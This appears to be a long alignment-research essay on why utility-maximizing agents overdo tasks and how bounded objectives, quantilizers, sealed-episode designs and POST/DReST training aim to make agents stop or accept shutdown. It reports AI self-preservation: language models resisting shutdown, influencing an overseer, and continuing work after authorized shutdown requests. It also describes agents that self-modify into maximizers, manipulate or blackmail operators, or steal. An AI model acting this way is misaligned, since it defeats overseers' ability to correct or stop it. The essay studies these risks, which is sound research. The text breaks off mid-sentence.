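A broom that maximizes expected utility maximizes P, the probability that the cauldron is full, so it prefers a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron to a 99.9% chance. It floods the workshop even though its utility can never exceed 1. Soares points out that the broom doesn't get a point for every bucket, a reward that would obviously encourage it to overfill the cauldron.

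For the tank, the argument needs five premises:

1. A full tank has a utility of 1, and anything else has a utility of 0.
2. The agent does whatever has the highest expected utility.
3. Its probability of success never reaches 1.
4. More effort always raises that probability a little.
5. Effort costs nothing.

If all five are true, the agent always has something better to do than stop.

Yudkowsky supports the premise about certainty in Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an encyclopedia entry on goals that an agent can fulfill with limited effort. He relies on Cromwell's rule, under which a reasoner should not give a probability of exactly 1 to anything that could conceivably be false. The broom's cameras might be faulty, or its memory might be corrupted. Soares adds that the cauldron might have a leak, or that "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Adding another bucket of water helps in all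 of these cases and doesn't lower the broom's utility in any other.

An agent whose goal is to fill a tank will never switch off the pump if it reasons that the tank might only appear full. More water would help in that case, and it would make no difference to the agent's utility if the tank is already full.

The argument doesn't assume that the agent is ambitious. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, complains that stories about AI taking over the world give machines the psychology of an alpha male. The broom has no such psychology; Soares stresses that it never rebels against Mickey's code and, if anything, pursues its objective too effectively.

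This argument holds only if the agent is still running after it appears to have succeeded and still weighs probabilities. A reinforcement learner cannot keep pumping if its episode ends when the tank is filled to the mark. An agent written in the GOAL programming language deletes the goal as soon as it believes the tank is full, without considering how confident it is.

### Can more effort always reduce the doubt?

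An agent may be uncertain and still have no way to reduce its uncertainty, so the premise about more effort doesn't follow from Cromwell's rule. Checking and pumping each need their own argument for that premise.

Checking the tank's water level raises the probability of success only because the agent will pump more if the check reveals a problem. In decision theory, information has no value if it can't change a decision, so the check is useless if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result.

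Repeated checks can also stop being informative. Suppose the agent starts with a 0.2 probability that the tank isn't full. The gauge always reads "full" when the tank is full. When the tank isn't full, a working gauge reads "full" one time in ten, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the gauge is permanently stuck on "full". After one reading of "full", the probability that the tank isn't full falls to about 0.025, and after three it is about 0.0005. But it can never fall below about 0.00025, however often the agent reads the gauge, because a stuck gauge gives the same readings as a full tank would.

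The agent could then use a dipstick, which fails for different reasons, to reduce its doubt further. Other doubts are harder to remove. If the agent's memory is faulty, it can't trust its record of any reading. Measuring also can't settle whether the owner meant the mark or the brim, so the agent would have to ask.

Pumping doesn't depend on information in this way, but it can do damage. Once the pump has run for an hour, another minute may be more likely to split a seam than to supply missing water. If so, more pumping lowers the probability of success, so the agent switches off the pump even if its objective doesn't penalize effort.

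The premise that an agent can still find ways to improve its odds of success is most plausible for one that is very capable. A pump controller with one gauge soon runs out of useful things to do. Bostrom has in mind a superintelligence that can design new instruments, build spare tanks and check its own hardware. It is much harder to be sure that such an agent has run out of options.

### What a small cost changes

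Suppose more effort always helps, but each check carries a penalty of 0.00001, on a scale where success is worth 1. The agent again starts with a doubt of 0.2. At each check, it tops up the tank if necessary, and its remaining doubt falls to a tenth of what it was.

| Check | Doubt before | Doubt after | Gain | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | yes |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.018 | yes |
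| 3 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.0018 | yes |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 0.00018 | yes |
| 5 | 0.00002 | 0.000002 | 0.000018 | yes |
| 6 | 0.000002 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000018 | no |

The agent stops after five checks, when it is 99.9998% sure that the tank is full.

If success is worth a million times more, every gain in the table is a million times larger, but the agent makes only six more checks, stopping after eleven. In general, if d is the initial doubt, V the value of success and c the penalty for each check, the number of checks is log₁₀(0.9dV/c), rounded up.

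The result is less reassuring if the checks are less effective. Suppose the doubt is 0.2/(n + 1) after n checks, so that the first check halves it and each later check reduces it by less. With the original stakes, the agent makes 140 checks. With stakes a million times higher, it makes about 141,000. It still stops, but the amount of work it does now depends heavily on the value of success.

If each check lowers the agent's utility by a fixed amount and the gains from checking shrink toward zero, the agent eventually stops. The argument for endless work therefore holds only if effort doesn't lower utility. This is true of the broom because Soares defined its utility as 1 for a full tank and 0 for anything else, so it gains nothing by saving electricity unless it might need that electricity to fill the tank. A designer who wants the agent to stop has to include a penalty for effort in the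 objective.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow criticizes arguments about superintelligence that overlook what an agent must give up to gain something useful. He writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Similarly, an agent may find that checking again whether it has achieved its goal would be useful but not worth doing.

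Some people answer that costs would be much lower for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer already assumes something about the agent's desires. His reply succeeds against confident claims about an unknown agent, but it doesn't apply to the broom, because the broom's objective is fully specified and contains no costs.

### Costs that fall on others

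An agent that is penalized for its own effort can still harm other people. Suppose the pump agent has made its five checks and its remaining doubt is 0.000002. Leaving the pump on all night would cut that doubt tenfold, a gain of 0.0000018, while the penalty for the electricity would be 0.000001. Since the gain is larger, the agent leaves the pump on and floods the workshop.

Soares contrasts the broom's utility function with what a person would care about in the same situation. He scores the person's outcomes too, with −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 if someone gets killed and +0.2 if the result is funny. If the pump agent's objective included the −10 for flooding, even a one-in-ten-million chance of a flood would make it switch off the pump.

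But Soares's list ends with "a whole lot more", and a designer is unlikely to think of everything that covers. Any harm the objective leaves out doesn't lower the agent's score. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system optimizing it will often push the others to extreme values. The amount of water on the workshop floor is one of those other variables.

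Even a penalty for effort may not stop the work. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a harder-working mind and leave all the work to it. An agent penalized only for its own effort could likewise start a second machine that has no reason to stop. The designer would have to penalize the agent for that machine's work as well. An ordinary pump controller can't build such a machine, but an agent that can write and run programs might.

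### "As soon as possible"

An agent also has a reason to avoid extra work when its goal includes finishing quickly. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Sia would be irrational to improve her own mind or hoard resources first, because that would only delay the delivery.

One objection, from a forum post on over-verification, is that this covers only the time before the delivery. According to the post, Sia would still fetch the milk first, but might then turn the whole planet into computers to confirm that she had really fetched it.

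Whether Sia would keep working after a delivery depends on how much a late delivery is worth. Suppose an immediate delivery is worth 1, and each minute of delay takes 1% off the remaining value. Sia has delivered a carton, but there is a 0.001 chance that it was the wrong one. If she can find and correct the mistake within an hour, the correction is worth 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, so the expected gain from checking is about 0.00055. If this takes a day, the expected gain is about 0.0000000005, and if it takes years, the gain is even smaller.

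Sia should therefore read the label at once, and she has almost no reason to convert the planet. But if effort has no downside for her, even that slight reason is enough to make her do it, and the objection succeeds. If effort has even a small downside, Gallow's conclusion also holds after the delivery. In any case, he uses the example only to show that some goals make hoarding resources irrational in some situations.

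### Deadlines

The post recommends stating a time frame instead, such as "deliver a quart of milk in the next ten minutes". After ten minutes, nothing Sia does can change whether she achieved the goal, so further work on it is worth nothing to her, whereas impatience would only make later work gradually less valuable. *Superintelligence 12* likewise suggests that short time horizons should make long-term investments in infrastructure less attractive than working directly on the problem.

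In Arbital, Yudkowsky adds a deadline that the film doesn't mention. He supposes that Mickey wants the cauldron filled before 1 p.m. and counts it as full at 90%. Although this goal is limited in space and time, and the broom seems able to reach its maximum utility without much effort, each additional bucket before 1 p.m. still makes success slightly more probable. The broom therefore keeps adding water and floods the workshop.

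The post is mainly about what happens after the deadline, while Yudkowsky is concerned with the time before it. Suppose the pump agent starts at eleven and has to fill the tank by noon. If the tank is full at ten past eleven, the agent has 50 minutes left, enough to pump another five tankfuls onto the floor. With a deadline of twelve minutes past eleven, it could spill only a fifth of a tank, but a blown fuse that took five minutes to replace would make it miss the deadline. The owner has to choose between leaving time for repairs and limiting how long the agent can keep pumping once the tank is full.

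Both writers can be right about a machine of ordinary power. A short deadline would prevent it from turning a planet into computers, which takes a long time, but not from flooding a workshop, which takes less than an hour. They disagree about an agent that can do something drastic before the deadline. The post's author expects a time limit and a limited goal together to remove most of the danger. If Yudkowsky is right, the agent will use all the time it has, at up to its maximum effort, so the danger depends on how much it can do in that time. A deadline doesn't limit that, and I don't see anything else in the case for deadlines that does.

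If the tank must be full *at* noon, not just *by* noon, the agent also has to guard against leaks and people drawing water in the meantime. It might lock the taps to reduce the risk.

The agent has no reason to keep working after the deadline, but before it, the agent also has no reason to care what state it will leave things in. In Arbital's example, the broom could destroy the world after 1 p.m. without losing any utility. The hopping robot that learned to throw itself forward just before its time limit showed the same indifference on a small scale. A pump agent might run the motor so hard that it burns out one minute after its twelve o'clock deadline.

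Cromwell's rule also applies to clocks. If the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that its clock is fast, it can't be certain at five past twelve that noon has passed. If there is no penalty for effort, this doubt is a reason to keep pumping, though even the smallest penalty would outweigh it. If the owner also wants an accurate report on whether the tank was full at noon, checking remains useful after noon because the report is a separate goal.

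### The risks of drastic action

The forum post also defends goals that repeat, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year. An agent could make this year's count slightly more reliable by seizing all of Earth's resources to check for mistakes. But that might set off a geological catastrophe or provoke people to fight back, and either could interfere with next year's production. The post argues that each of these is more likely than a miscount after thousands of recounts. If seizing the resources raised this year's chance of success by one in a billion and lowered next year's by one in a million, the agent would lose a thousand times as much as it gained.

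Soares argues that a capable system has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown if being shut down would lower its score. An agent with a repeating goal, such as a quota for every future year, keeps that incentive indefinitely, and it may also have reason to build reserves in case of a bad year.

The risk that resistance poses to an agent also depends on how strong the agent is. The post's author says that resistance might succeed "especially early on", which implies that it would deter a more powerful agent less. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, an essay that favors giving AI systems what they want when this takes few resources, similarly warns that such systems are still at high risk of taking control once they are vastly more powerful than humanity. Fear of failure is therefore a better safeguard while people can still stop the agent.

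### Competing goals

People rarely keep checking a finished job forever, partly because they have other things to do. An agent that has to fill a tank and water a garden has the same reason to stop checking. Once it is 99.9998% sure the tank is full, it will achieve far more by watering the garden for an hour than by checking the tank for another hour.

Adding other goals draws an agent away from a finished one only while those other goals still need attention. The forum post describes an AI that wants an Armani suit, a Prada bag and a Rolex watch. Once it has all three, any of them could be a fake, so it has three things to verify instead of one. If the agent has no reason to save effort, adding more limited goals just gives it more to verify.

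If one of the goals is unlimited, the agent will probably leave the tank alone, but it won't stop working. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a person's need for oxygen, which is easy to satisfy, with a wish to make the world better, which can never be satisfied, and argue that the two preferences together can't be satisfied either. Leaving the tank alone would help an owner worried about a flooded workshop, but not someone worried about how many resources the agent will eventually use.

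### Do trained systems maximize expected utility?

All of this assumes an agent that compares probabilities and always takes the better option. An ordinary pump controller simply cuts the power when the float rises, and it has no estimate of success to improve. Gallow asks why a more intelligent system would have to be different. It might play chess or direct air traffic without wanting anything, just as most technology does its job now. He considers this doubt fair but sets it aside for the sake of argument.

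A participant in *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread*, an online discussion, suggests that advanced AI may not fit the model of a utility maximizer, since neither humans nor large organizations such as the United Nations fit it very well. The reply is that an agent that wasn't a maximizer would make more progress toward its goals if it turned itself into one. But this assumes that the agent wants as much progress as possible, which is the point in dispute. An agent that accepts a gauge reading and switches off has no obvious reason to rebuild itself to require more before stopping.

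Commercial pressure might also affect whether an agent stops. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* remarks that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a maximizer that never stopped. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect commercial pressure to favor persistent agents because they are more profitable. Both could be true, since customers want an agent that is filling a tank to persist until the tank is full and then stop.

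Yudkowsky and Soares also predict that training an AI not to try too hard would produce only a "surface patch". They think planning that pushes the world in one direction has a simpler and more stable structure than planning that pushes a little and then stops. They base this on their reading of past research and offer no experiment that tests it. Soares has better support for his claim that a program could be written to search for better actions indefinitely. Such an agent could therefore exist, but whether training tends to produce one remains open.

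Soares warns that even a system with a limited overall goal may contain subprocesses with open-ended objectives, such as one that keeps trying to reduce memory use. If a system keeps working after it has succeeded, an observer would have to find out which part is responsible and whether that part is maximizing anything. A language model that checks its work needlessly, for example, might be repeating a habit from training without calculating expected utility.

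## Can an objective be written so that the agent does enough and stops?

An agent that maximizes its probability of success keeps working as long as its objective doesn't penalize work. A designer can add a penalty for effort, but then has to think of everything else that should be penalized. Researchers have also proposed agents that accept any plan that is good enough, choose at random among plans that people might have made, count only the rewards within one episode, or have no preference about how long they run.

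### Accepting any plan that is good enough

Satisficing means accepting any option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. In Arbital's entry on tasks, a policy is acceptable if its expected utility is at least 0.95. If a full tank has a utility of 1 and anything else has a utility of 0, an acceptable policy gives at least a 95% chance of a full tank.

The broom's utility function capped the value of an outcome, so a policy slightly more likely to achieve the best outcome still scored higher. The 95% standard applies to the policies instead, so all policies that meet it satisfy the rule equally well.

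Suppose the pump agent is considering three policies:

| Policy | Chance of a full tank | Maximizer | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump for ten minutes and read the gauge | 96% | rejects | accepts |
| The same, then check with a dipstick | 99% | rejects | accepts |
| Pump all night and flood the workshop | 99.99% | chooses | accepts |

The maximizer has to pump all night, while the satisficer may choose any of the three options. The satisficing rule therefore permits excessive effort without requiring it. Yudkowsky acknowledges on Arbital that his broom could still meet the standard by flooding the workshop. He treats limits on side effects as a separate feature that the designer would have to add.

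What a satisficer does depends on how it searches. If it considers short plans first and takes the first one that passes, it will read the gauge and switch off the pump. If it considers pumping all night first, it will flood the workshop. The designer could tell it to choose the passing plan that uses the least water, but that is another penalty on effort, and it limits only water use.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a more troubling plan that meets the target. Its example is an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose target is an expected utility of 9. The agent reaches the target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9, and it then stops making and counting them. But an agent that can modify itself could also reach the target by turning itself into a maximizer. A maximizer chooses the option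 it expects to be best, so it should do at least as well as a satisficer in the same position. If the satisficer has a plan that meets the target, becoming a maximizer should therefore meet it too, as long as the change is easy and nobody punishes the agent for making it.

This argument proves less than the title suggests. Becoming a maximizer passes the test, but so does reading the gauge, and the rule doesn't rank one above the other. Armstrong's later post, *Satisficers' undefined behaviour* (2015), has a more accurate title. Becoming a maximizer is still worrying because it works for almost any target, and an agent with a difficult target might find few other plans that pass.

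The standard is also hard to set. A 95% standard may leave the owner with an empty tank one day in twenty. But if the standard is 99.9%, an agent with an unreliable gauge may have no policy that meets it, and then the rule doesn't determine what the agent should do.

The designer also needs to cap the utility of any outcome. Without a cap, Armstrong's agent could accept a one-in-a-million chance of making nine million paperclips, because that gamble also has an expected utility of 9. The pump agent can't accept such a gamble, because a full tank is worth only 1 and a policy needs at least a 95% chance of success to be acceptable.

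### Choosing at random from trusted plans

A satisficer doesn't distinguish between a normal way of filling the tank and a bizarre one. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that does. The designer gives it a fraction q and a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how often human caretakers have taken each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones, stopping when their trusted probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to those probabilities.

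Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, write this as a formula. If P(x) is the trusted probability of an action x, the quantilizer's probability Q(x) is:

- P(x)/q if x is above the cutoff
- 0 if x is below the cutoff
- a share of P(x)/q if x is exactly at the cutoff, so that all the probabilities add up to 1

Q(x) is therefore never more than P(x)/q. If c(x) is the expected cost of an action and is never negative, then

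Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ Σ (P(x)/q)c(x) = (1/q) × Σ P(x)c(x).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the last sum is the expected cost of drawing an action from the trusted distribution. So quantilizing multiplies the expected cost by at most 1/q.

Suppose the tank's caretaker has this record:

| What the caretaker does | Share of days | Chance of a full tank |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps for 8 minutes | 30% | 60% |
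| Pumps for 10 minutes | 40% | 90% |
| Pumps for 11 minutes and checks with a dipstick | 29.9% | 98% |
| Falls asleep and pumps all night | 0.1% | 99.99% |

If a flood costs 1,000 and nothing else costs anything, the results for different values of q are:

| q | Chance of a full tank | Chance of a flood | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the caretaker) | 83.4% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 98.0% | 1% | 10 |
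| 0.01 | 98.2% | 10% | 100 |
| 0.001 (same as a maximizer) | 99.99% | 100% | 1,000 |

With q = 0.1, the agent fills the tank much more reliably than the caretaker, and it almost always uses the dipstick. Lowering q further mostly makes floods more likely.

The designer doesn't need to know the cost function or complete Soares's list of everything a person would care about, because the bound holds for a wet floor, a burned-out motor or an injured neighbor. The bound also applies to overrunning itself. If caretakers keep pumping after the tank is full on one day in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will do so on at most one day in 100.

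*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, whereas an agent that optimized as hard as possible might end up choosing only among bad apples. The paper also raises the problem of where to get a trusted distribution. Caretakers leave records of filling tanks, but a job that nobody has done before has no such records. A quantilizer also can't choose an action that the trusted distribution gives a probability of 0, so it can't invent a better way to fill a tank.

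The bound covers one draw from the distribution. If the agent makes a separate draw every minute for ten minutes, each draw can multiply the risk by 1/q. With q = 0.1, the factor for the whole sequence could reach 10¹⁰. The designer can avoid this by having the agent draw one plan for the whole morning.

The designer also has to choose q, usually without knowing the chance of a flood. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a related agent with a fixed threshold and leaves open when such an agent could adjust the threshold itself.

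Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that limiting the amount of optimization is worthwhile, arguing that it restricts all of an agent's planning and execution and significantly reduces performance. In the tank example the loss is less than two percentage points, but some tasks may be solvable only by plans that people rarely try. The paper is more favorable to myopic training, which does not update the agent based on outcomes beyond a limited time horizon, because an agent trained this way can still plan well within that horizon.

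### Confining the objective to one episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) combines a short horizon with a physical barrier. Its agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it rewards. BoMAI chooses actions only to maximize its reward in the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. It can't affect the outside world until then, and by then it has received all the reward it is maximizing, so it has nothing to gain from power outside the room.

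If the tank's owner took the filling problem into the room, the agent would propose a pumping schedule and the owner would score it, then leave and run the pump. Whether the tank was full at noon could no longer affect the agent's reward, so the agent would have no reason to check the tank or take control of the pump.

An episode alone doesn't provide this protection when the agent controls the pump directly, because the agent can still flood the workshop before the episode ends. Cohen and colleagues' design prevents this by separating the agent from the tank, so that the agent can only give advice.

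Their result depends on several assumptions:

- **The seal works.** The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, after the episode has ended.
- **The truth is among the candidates.** The agent starts with a set of possible models of the world, and at least one of them is perfectly accurate.
- **Dangerous models need more memory.** Any sufficiently accurate model in which the agent's effects on the outside world can change its rewards uses more memory than a perfectly accurate model without this mistake. Cohen and colleagues call this the Space Requirements Assumption.
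- **The agent strongly favors models that need little memory.** The guarantee becomes certain only in the limit, as this penalty on memory grows more severe.

The assumption about memory matters because an agent in a sealed room may not believe that the room is sealed. It might predict every reward correctly while believing that its rewards depend on something outside, and such an agent could still seek power.

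The proof rules this out in three steps. With enough experience, the agent's favored model predicts accurately. By the Space Requirements Assumption, an accurate model with the dangerous mistake uses more memory than the true one. With a severe enough penalty, the agent very likely stops favoring models that use more memory than the true one, so from some episode on, its favored model doesn't have the mistake.

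To support the assumption, Cohen and colleagues report that among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. This fits the idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it doesn't test the claim about dangerous models. The guarantee also applies only in the limit. For the time before that, they offer informal reasons for optimism, mainly that the agent should quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would, but the algorithm would take far too much computation to run.

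Even in the limit, the agent has an incentive to convince the operator rather than to be right. It might propose a schedule that looks sensible but floods the workshop. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator can learn from such failures and, in a later episode, ask the agent for the best argument against a new proposal.

Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail more serious. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They answer that the agent could carry out the threat only through the operator, who can choose to do nothing after leaving. That works if the operator knows which of his actions would do the damage, but they also note that he might act for the agent without knowing it.

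### Having no preference about how long it runs

An owner can always end a task by switching the agent off, provided the agent doesn't resist. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents so that they don't mind when this happens. He calls one possible life of an agent, up to its shutdown, a trajectory, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. His condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). It has two parts:

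1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A pump agent that satisfies POST would always choose to fill more tanks by ten o'clock if the owner switches it off at ten either way. If it had to choose between running until ten and running until noon, it would choose at random, no matter how many more tanks it could fill by noon.

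This is different from valuing both lengths equally, because then one extra tank by noon would give the agent a reason to stay on. Thornley compares POST to choosing ice cream. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Economists call such preferences incomplete. The ice cream eater would still reject the mint if it had raisins in it, but nothing can make a POST agent prefer one length to another.

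Outside training, an agent rarely knows exactly how long it will run, so it chooses between gambles. Thornley therefore adds a condition that he expects any competent agent to satisfy. If you don't care which flavor of ice cream you get, you won't bribe the seller to make one flavor more likely. Similarly, an agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to make one length more likely. Thornley calls this *neutrality* and proves it from these conditions.

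More precisely, suppose two options give a positive probability to the same set of lengths. If the first option is at least as good as the second for every length, and better for at least one, a neutral agent always chooses the first. Here is Thornley's main example, with tanks in place of his paperclips:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stops after step 1 | 1 tank (probability 0.9) | 0 tanks (probability 0.1) |
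| Agent stops after step 2 | 3 tanks (probability 0.1) | 2 tanks (probability 0.9) |
| Expected number of tanks | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the expected number of tanks resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options row by row and allows shutdown, because resisting would leave it with one fewer tank in both rows.

Thornley concludes that a neutral agent won't resist shutdown when resisting would leave it less time and energy for its goal, which he thinks is almost always the case. There can be exceptions. For example, an agent might build something over its own off switch just because that is the most convenient place. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

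Neutrality doesn't settle cases where one option is better for one length and worse for another. Suppose an agent that services the pump fills no tanks if it is switched off after step 1 and three if it is switched off after step 2, while an agent that skips the service fills one tank either way. Thornley's extended condition, Neutrality+, has the agent add up an option's expected utility at each length, ignoring how likely the option makes each length. If each tank is worth 1, servicing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and skipping scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent services the pump. In effect, it plans as if it couldn't influence when it will be switched off.

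None of this makes the agent stop on its own. A neutral agent with the broom's utility function would keep adding water until somebody switched it off, so the owner would still have to notice that the tank is full.

### A reward for varying the length

Training an agent to choose at random is difficult because a fully observed environment with ordinary rewards always has a best policy that doesn't involve chance. Thornley and his collaborators therefore use a reward scheme called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent goes through the same small environment many times in a row without seeing or remembering which trajectory lengths it chose before. It gets less reward for lengths it has chosen often.

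Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, with Thornley as a co-author, use environments in which an agent collects coins. In round i, a coin of value c earns the reward

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here a is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most the agent could collect at that length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The fraction (i − 1)/k is the number of times the agent would have chosen each length so far if it had chosen them all equally often.

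Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the short one ten times in a row. In round 11, the factor for the short length is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and for the long one it is 0.9⁻⁵, or about 1.69. Switching would be best, but the agent can't remember that it is due to switch, so the best it can do is choose each length with a probability of one half. Because the reward is divided by m, the agent earns as much for collecting everything available in a short run as in a long one. Cullen and colleagues cite a proof that any policy maximizing this reward over more than one round chooses between lengths as randomly as possible and is as effective as possible at each length.

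### Experiments on grids and a language model

The first test of DReST trained simple agents on a single grid. Cullen and colleagues tested whether the training carries over to grids the agents had not seen. Each grid had walls, coins and a button that delayed shutdown by a few steps. They used 976 grids for training and 200 for the final test. Many of them were rotated, mirrored or shifted copies, but no test grid was a copy of a training grid. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps, with five random seeds for each.

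They measured *usefulness* as the expected share of the available coins an agent collected, given the length it chose. They measured *neutrality* as the entropy of its choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses both equally often.

| Agent on the test grids | Usefulness | Neutrality |
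|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

A neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length about 79% of the time. That may be enough, because Thornley's argument requires the choice to be random but doesn't require an even split.

Cullen and colleagues were surprised that the DReST agents were also more useful. On the training grids, PPO had done better with the ordinary reward (0.947 against 0.886), so they suspect that random choices kept the DReST agents from memorizing those grids. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

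They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. They described the grids in words and asked the model to choose among five courses of action, such as pressing the button and collecting the more valuable coin. They trained it on 400 prompts and tested it on 1,000 others with higher coin values. Trained with the ordinary reward, the model pressed the button and took the better coin every time. Trained with DReST, it did so 436 times, and the other 564 times it didn't press the button and took the coin it could still reach. Both models scored 1.0 on usefulness, though the DReST model took significantly longer to reach that score. The DReST model scored 0.966 on neutrality.

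A further test asked whether this training also makes the model less likely to interfere with people. In 100 prompts, the model could influence a human overseer who was going to shut it down. The published example gives these numbers:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseer alone | 21 coins (probability 0.9) | 46 coins (probability 0.1) | 23.5 |
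| Influence the overseer | 8 coins (probability 0.25) | 30 coins (probability 0.75) | 24.5 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and the DReST model 47%. This is a large drop, but a neutral agent should never choose to influence the overseer, because that option is worse for both lengths. A rate of 47% is about what we would expect from a model that had learned to pick at random between a short-run option and a long-run option. The experiment therefore gives little support to the step from POST to neutrality. Cullen and colleagues say they will test how well agents trained for POST satisfy Neutrality+.

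### Objections to same-length preferences

The 47% result resembles an objection Thornley anticipates, that an agent with no preference between lengths might toss a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown. He replies that a competent agent never completely rules out any length, so resisting and allowing shutdown are both gambles over the same lengths, and neutrality requires the agent to allow shutdown every time. This follows from his conditions, but a trained model may not satisfy all of them.

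Neutral agents can also be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. If it steals, there is a 99% chance that people will shut it down before it can earn another $100. If it works honestly, the chance is only 1%. Theft brings in a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so a neutral agent that cares only about the user's balance steals. On average, this leaves the user with about $3 instead of $100. Thornley answers that people can shut the thief down and retrain it to care about the law, because it won't resist. That helps only if people can repair the damage from the first theft.

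Another objection is that a neutral agent might build agents that aren't neutral. Thornley argues that exact copies would be neutral too, and that making a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require a training process people could notice.

A subtler problem arises when the agent can arrange in advance to resist shutdown only if things go well. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether its last step earns $3 or nothing, and people are likely to shut it down early only if the result is good. The agent could build a robot that prevents this early shutdown. More of its long runs would then include the $3. In Thornley's example, this raises their average total from $2.50 to about $3.33. Short runs would still total $2, so a neutral agent builds the robot if doing so uses no resources. Thornley thinks the problem is unlikely to be serious, because the agent must be able to commit itself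 in advance and building such robots takes resources. A neutral agent would also choose the method that uses the fewest resources, which is likely to be easy for people to see.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) objects to the loss of performance. Thorstad describes a grid on which the agent has two steps by default and can press a button to get three more. A DReST agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring, so there is no limit to how many coins it can forgo. He compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, but overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely.

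Thornley replies to this kind of comparison that the tax dodger goes wrong because he would rather be free and have paid, whereas a POST agent has no preference for a long, productive life over a short one. That defends the agent's consistency, but Thorstad is concerned with what its owner loses. If the tank is nine tenths full, a neutral agent won't make a small sacrifice to get another minute, even though its owner might gladly do so. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out such losses. They chose it because an agent that always takes the longer run has the kind of preference that might lead it to resist shutdown.

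Whether the loss is worth accepting depends partly on how readily agents resist shutdown without such training. Thorstad thinks the evidence of such resistance is weak. In one experiment he discusses, three leading models resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time while solving math problems. But when DeepMind researchers told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared.

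*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley also co-authored, tested agents in more realistic conditions. It inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents doing programming and command-line tasks, and gave each agent a tool to verify that a request was authorized. None of the seven models tested complied fully in every scenario. The highest rate of resistance was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of command-line tasks. Some agents verified that a request was authorized and still kept working, explaining that they were putting their unfinished work first.

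## Does a trained policy inherit the time limits of its training?

BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, has an objective that explicitly ends with the episode. Most reinforcement learners have episodes only in training. In use, nobody drains the tank and starts again when the water reaches the mark, so the policy keeps choosing actions and may or may not act as if the task is finished.

### Events that can't affect the update

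Many learning algorithms, including PPO, adjust the policy directly by following a *policy gradient*. Let θ be the policy's adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, and let π(aₜ|sₜ) be the probability it gives to action aₜ in state sₜ. After an episode of n steps, REINFORCE, the simplest of these algorithms, changes θ in the direction

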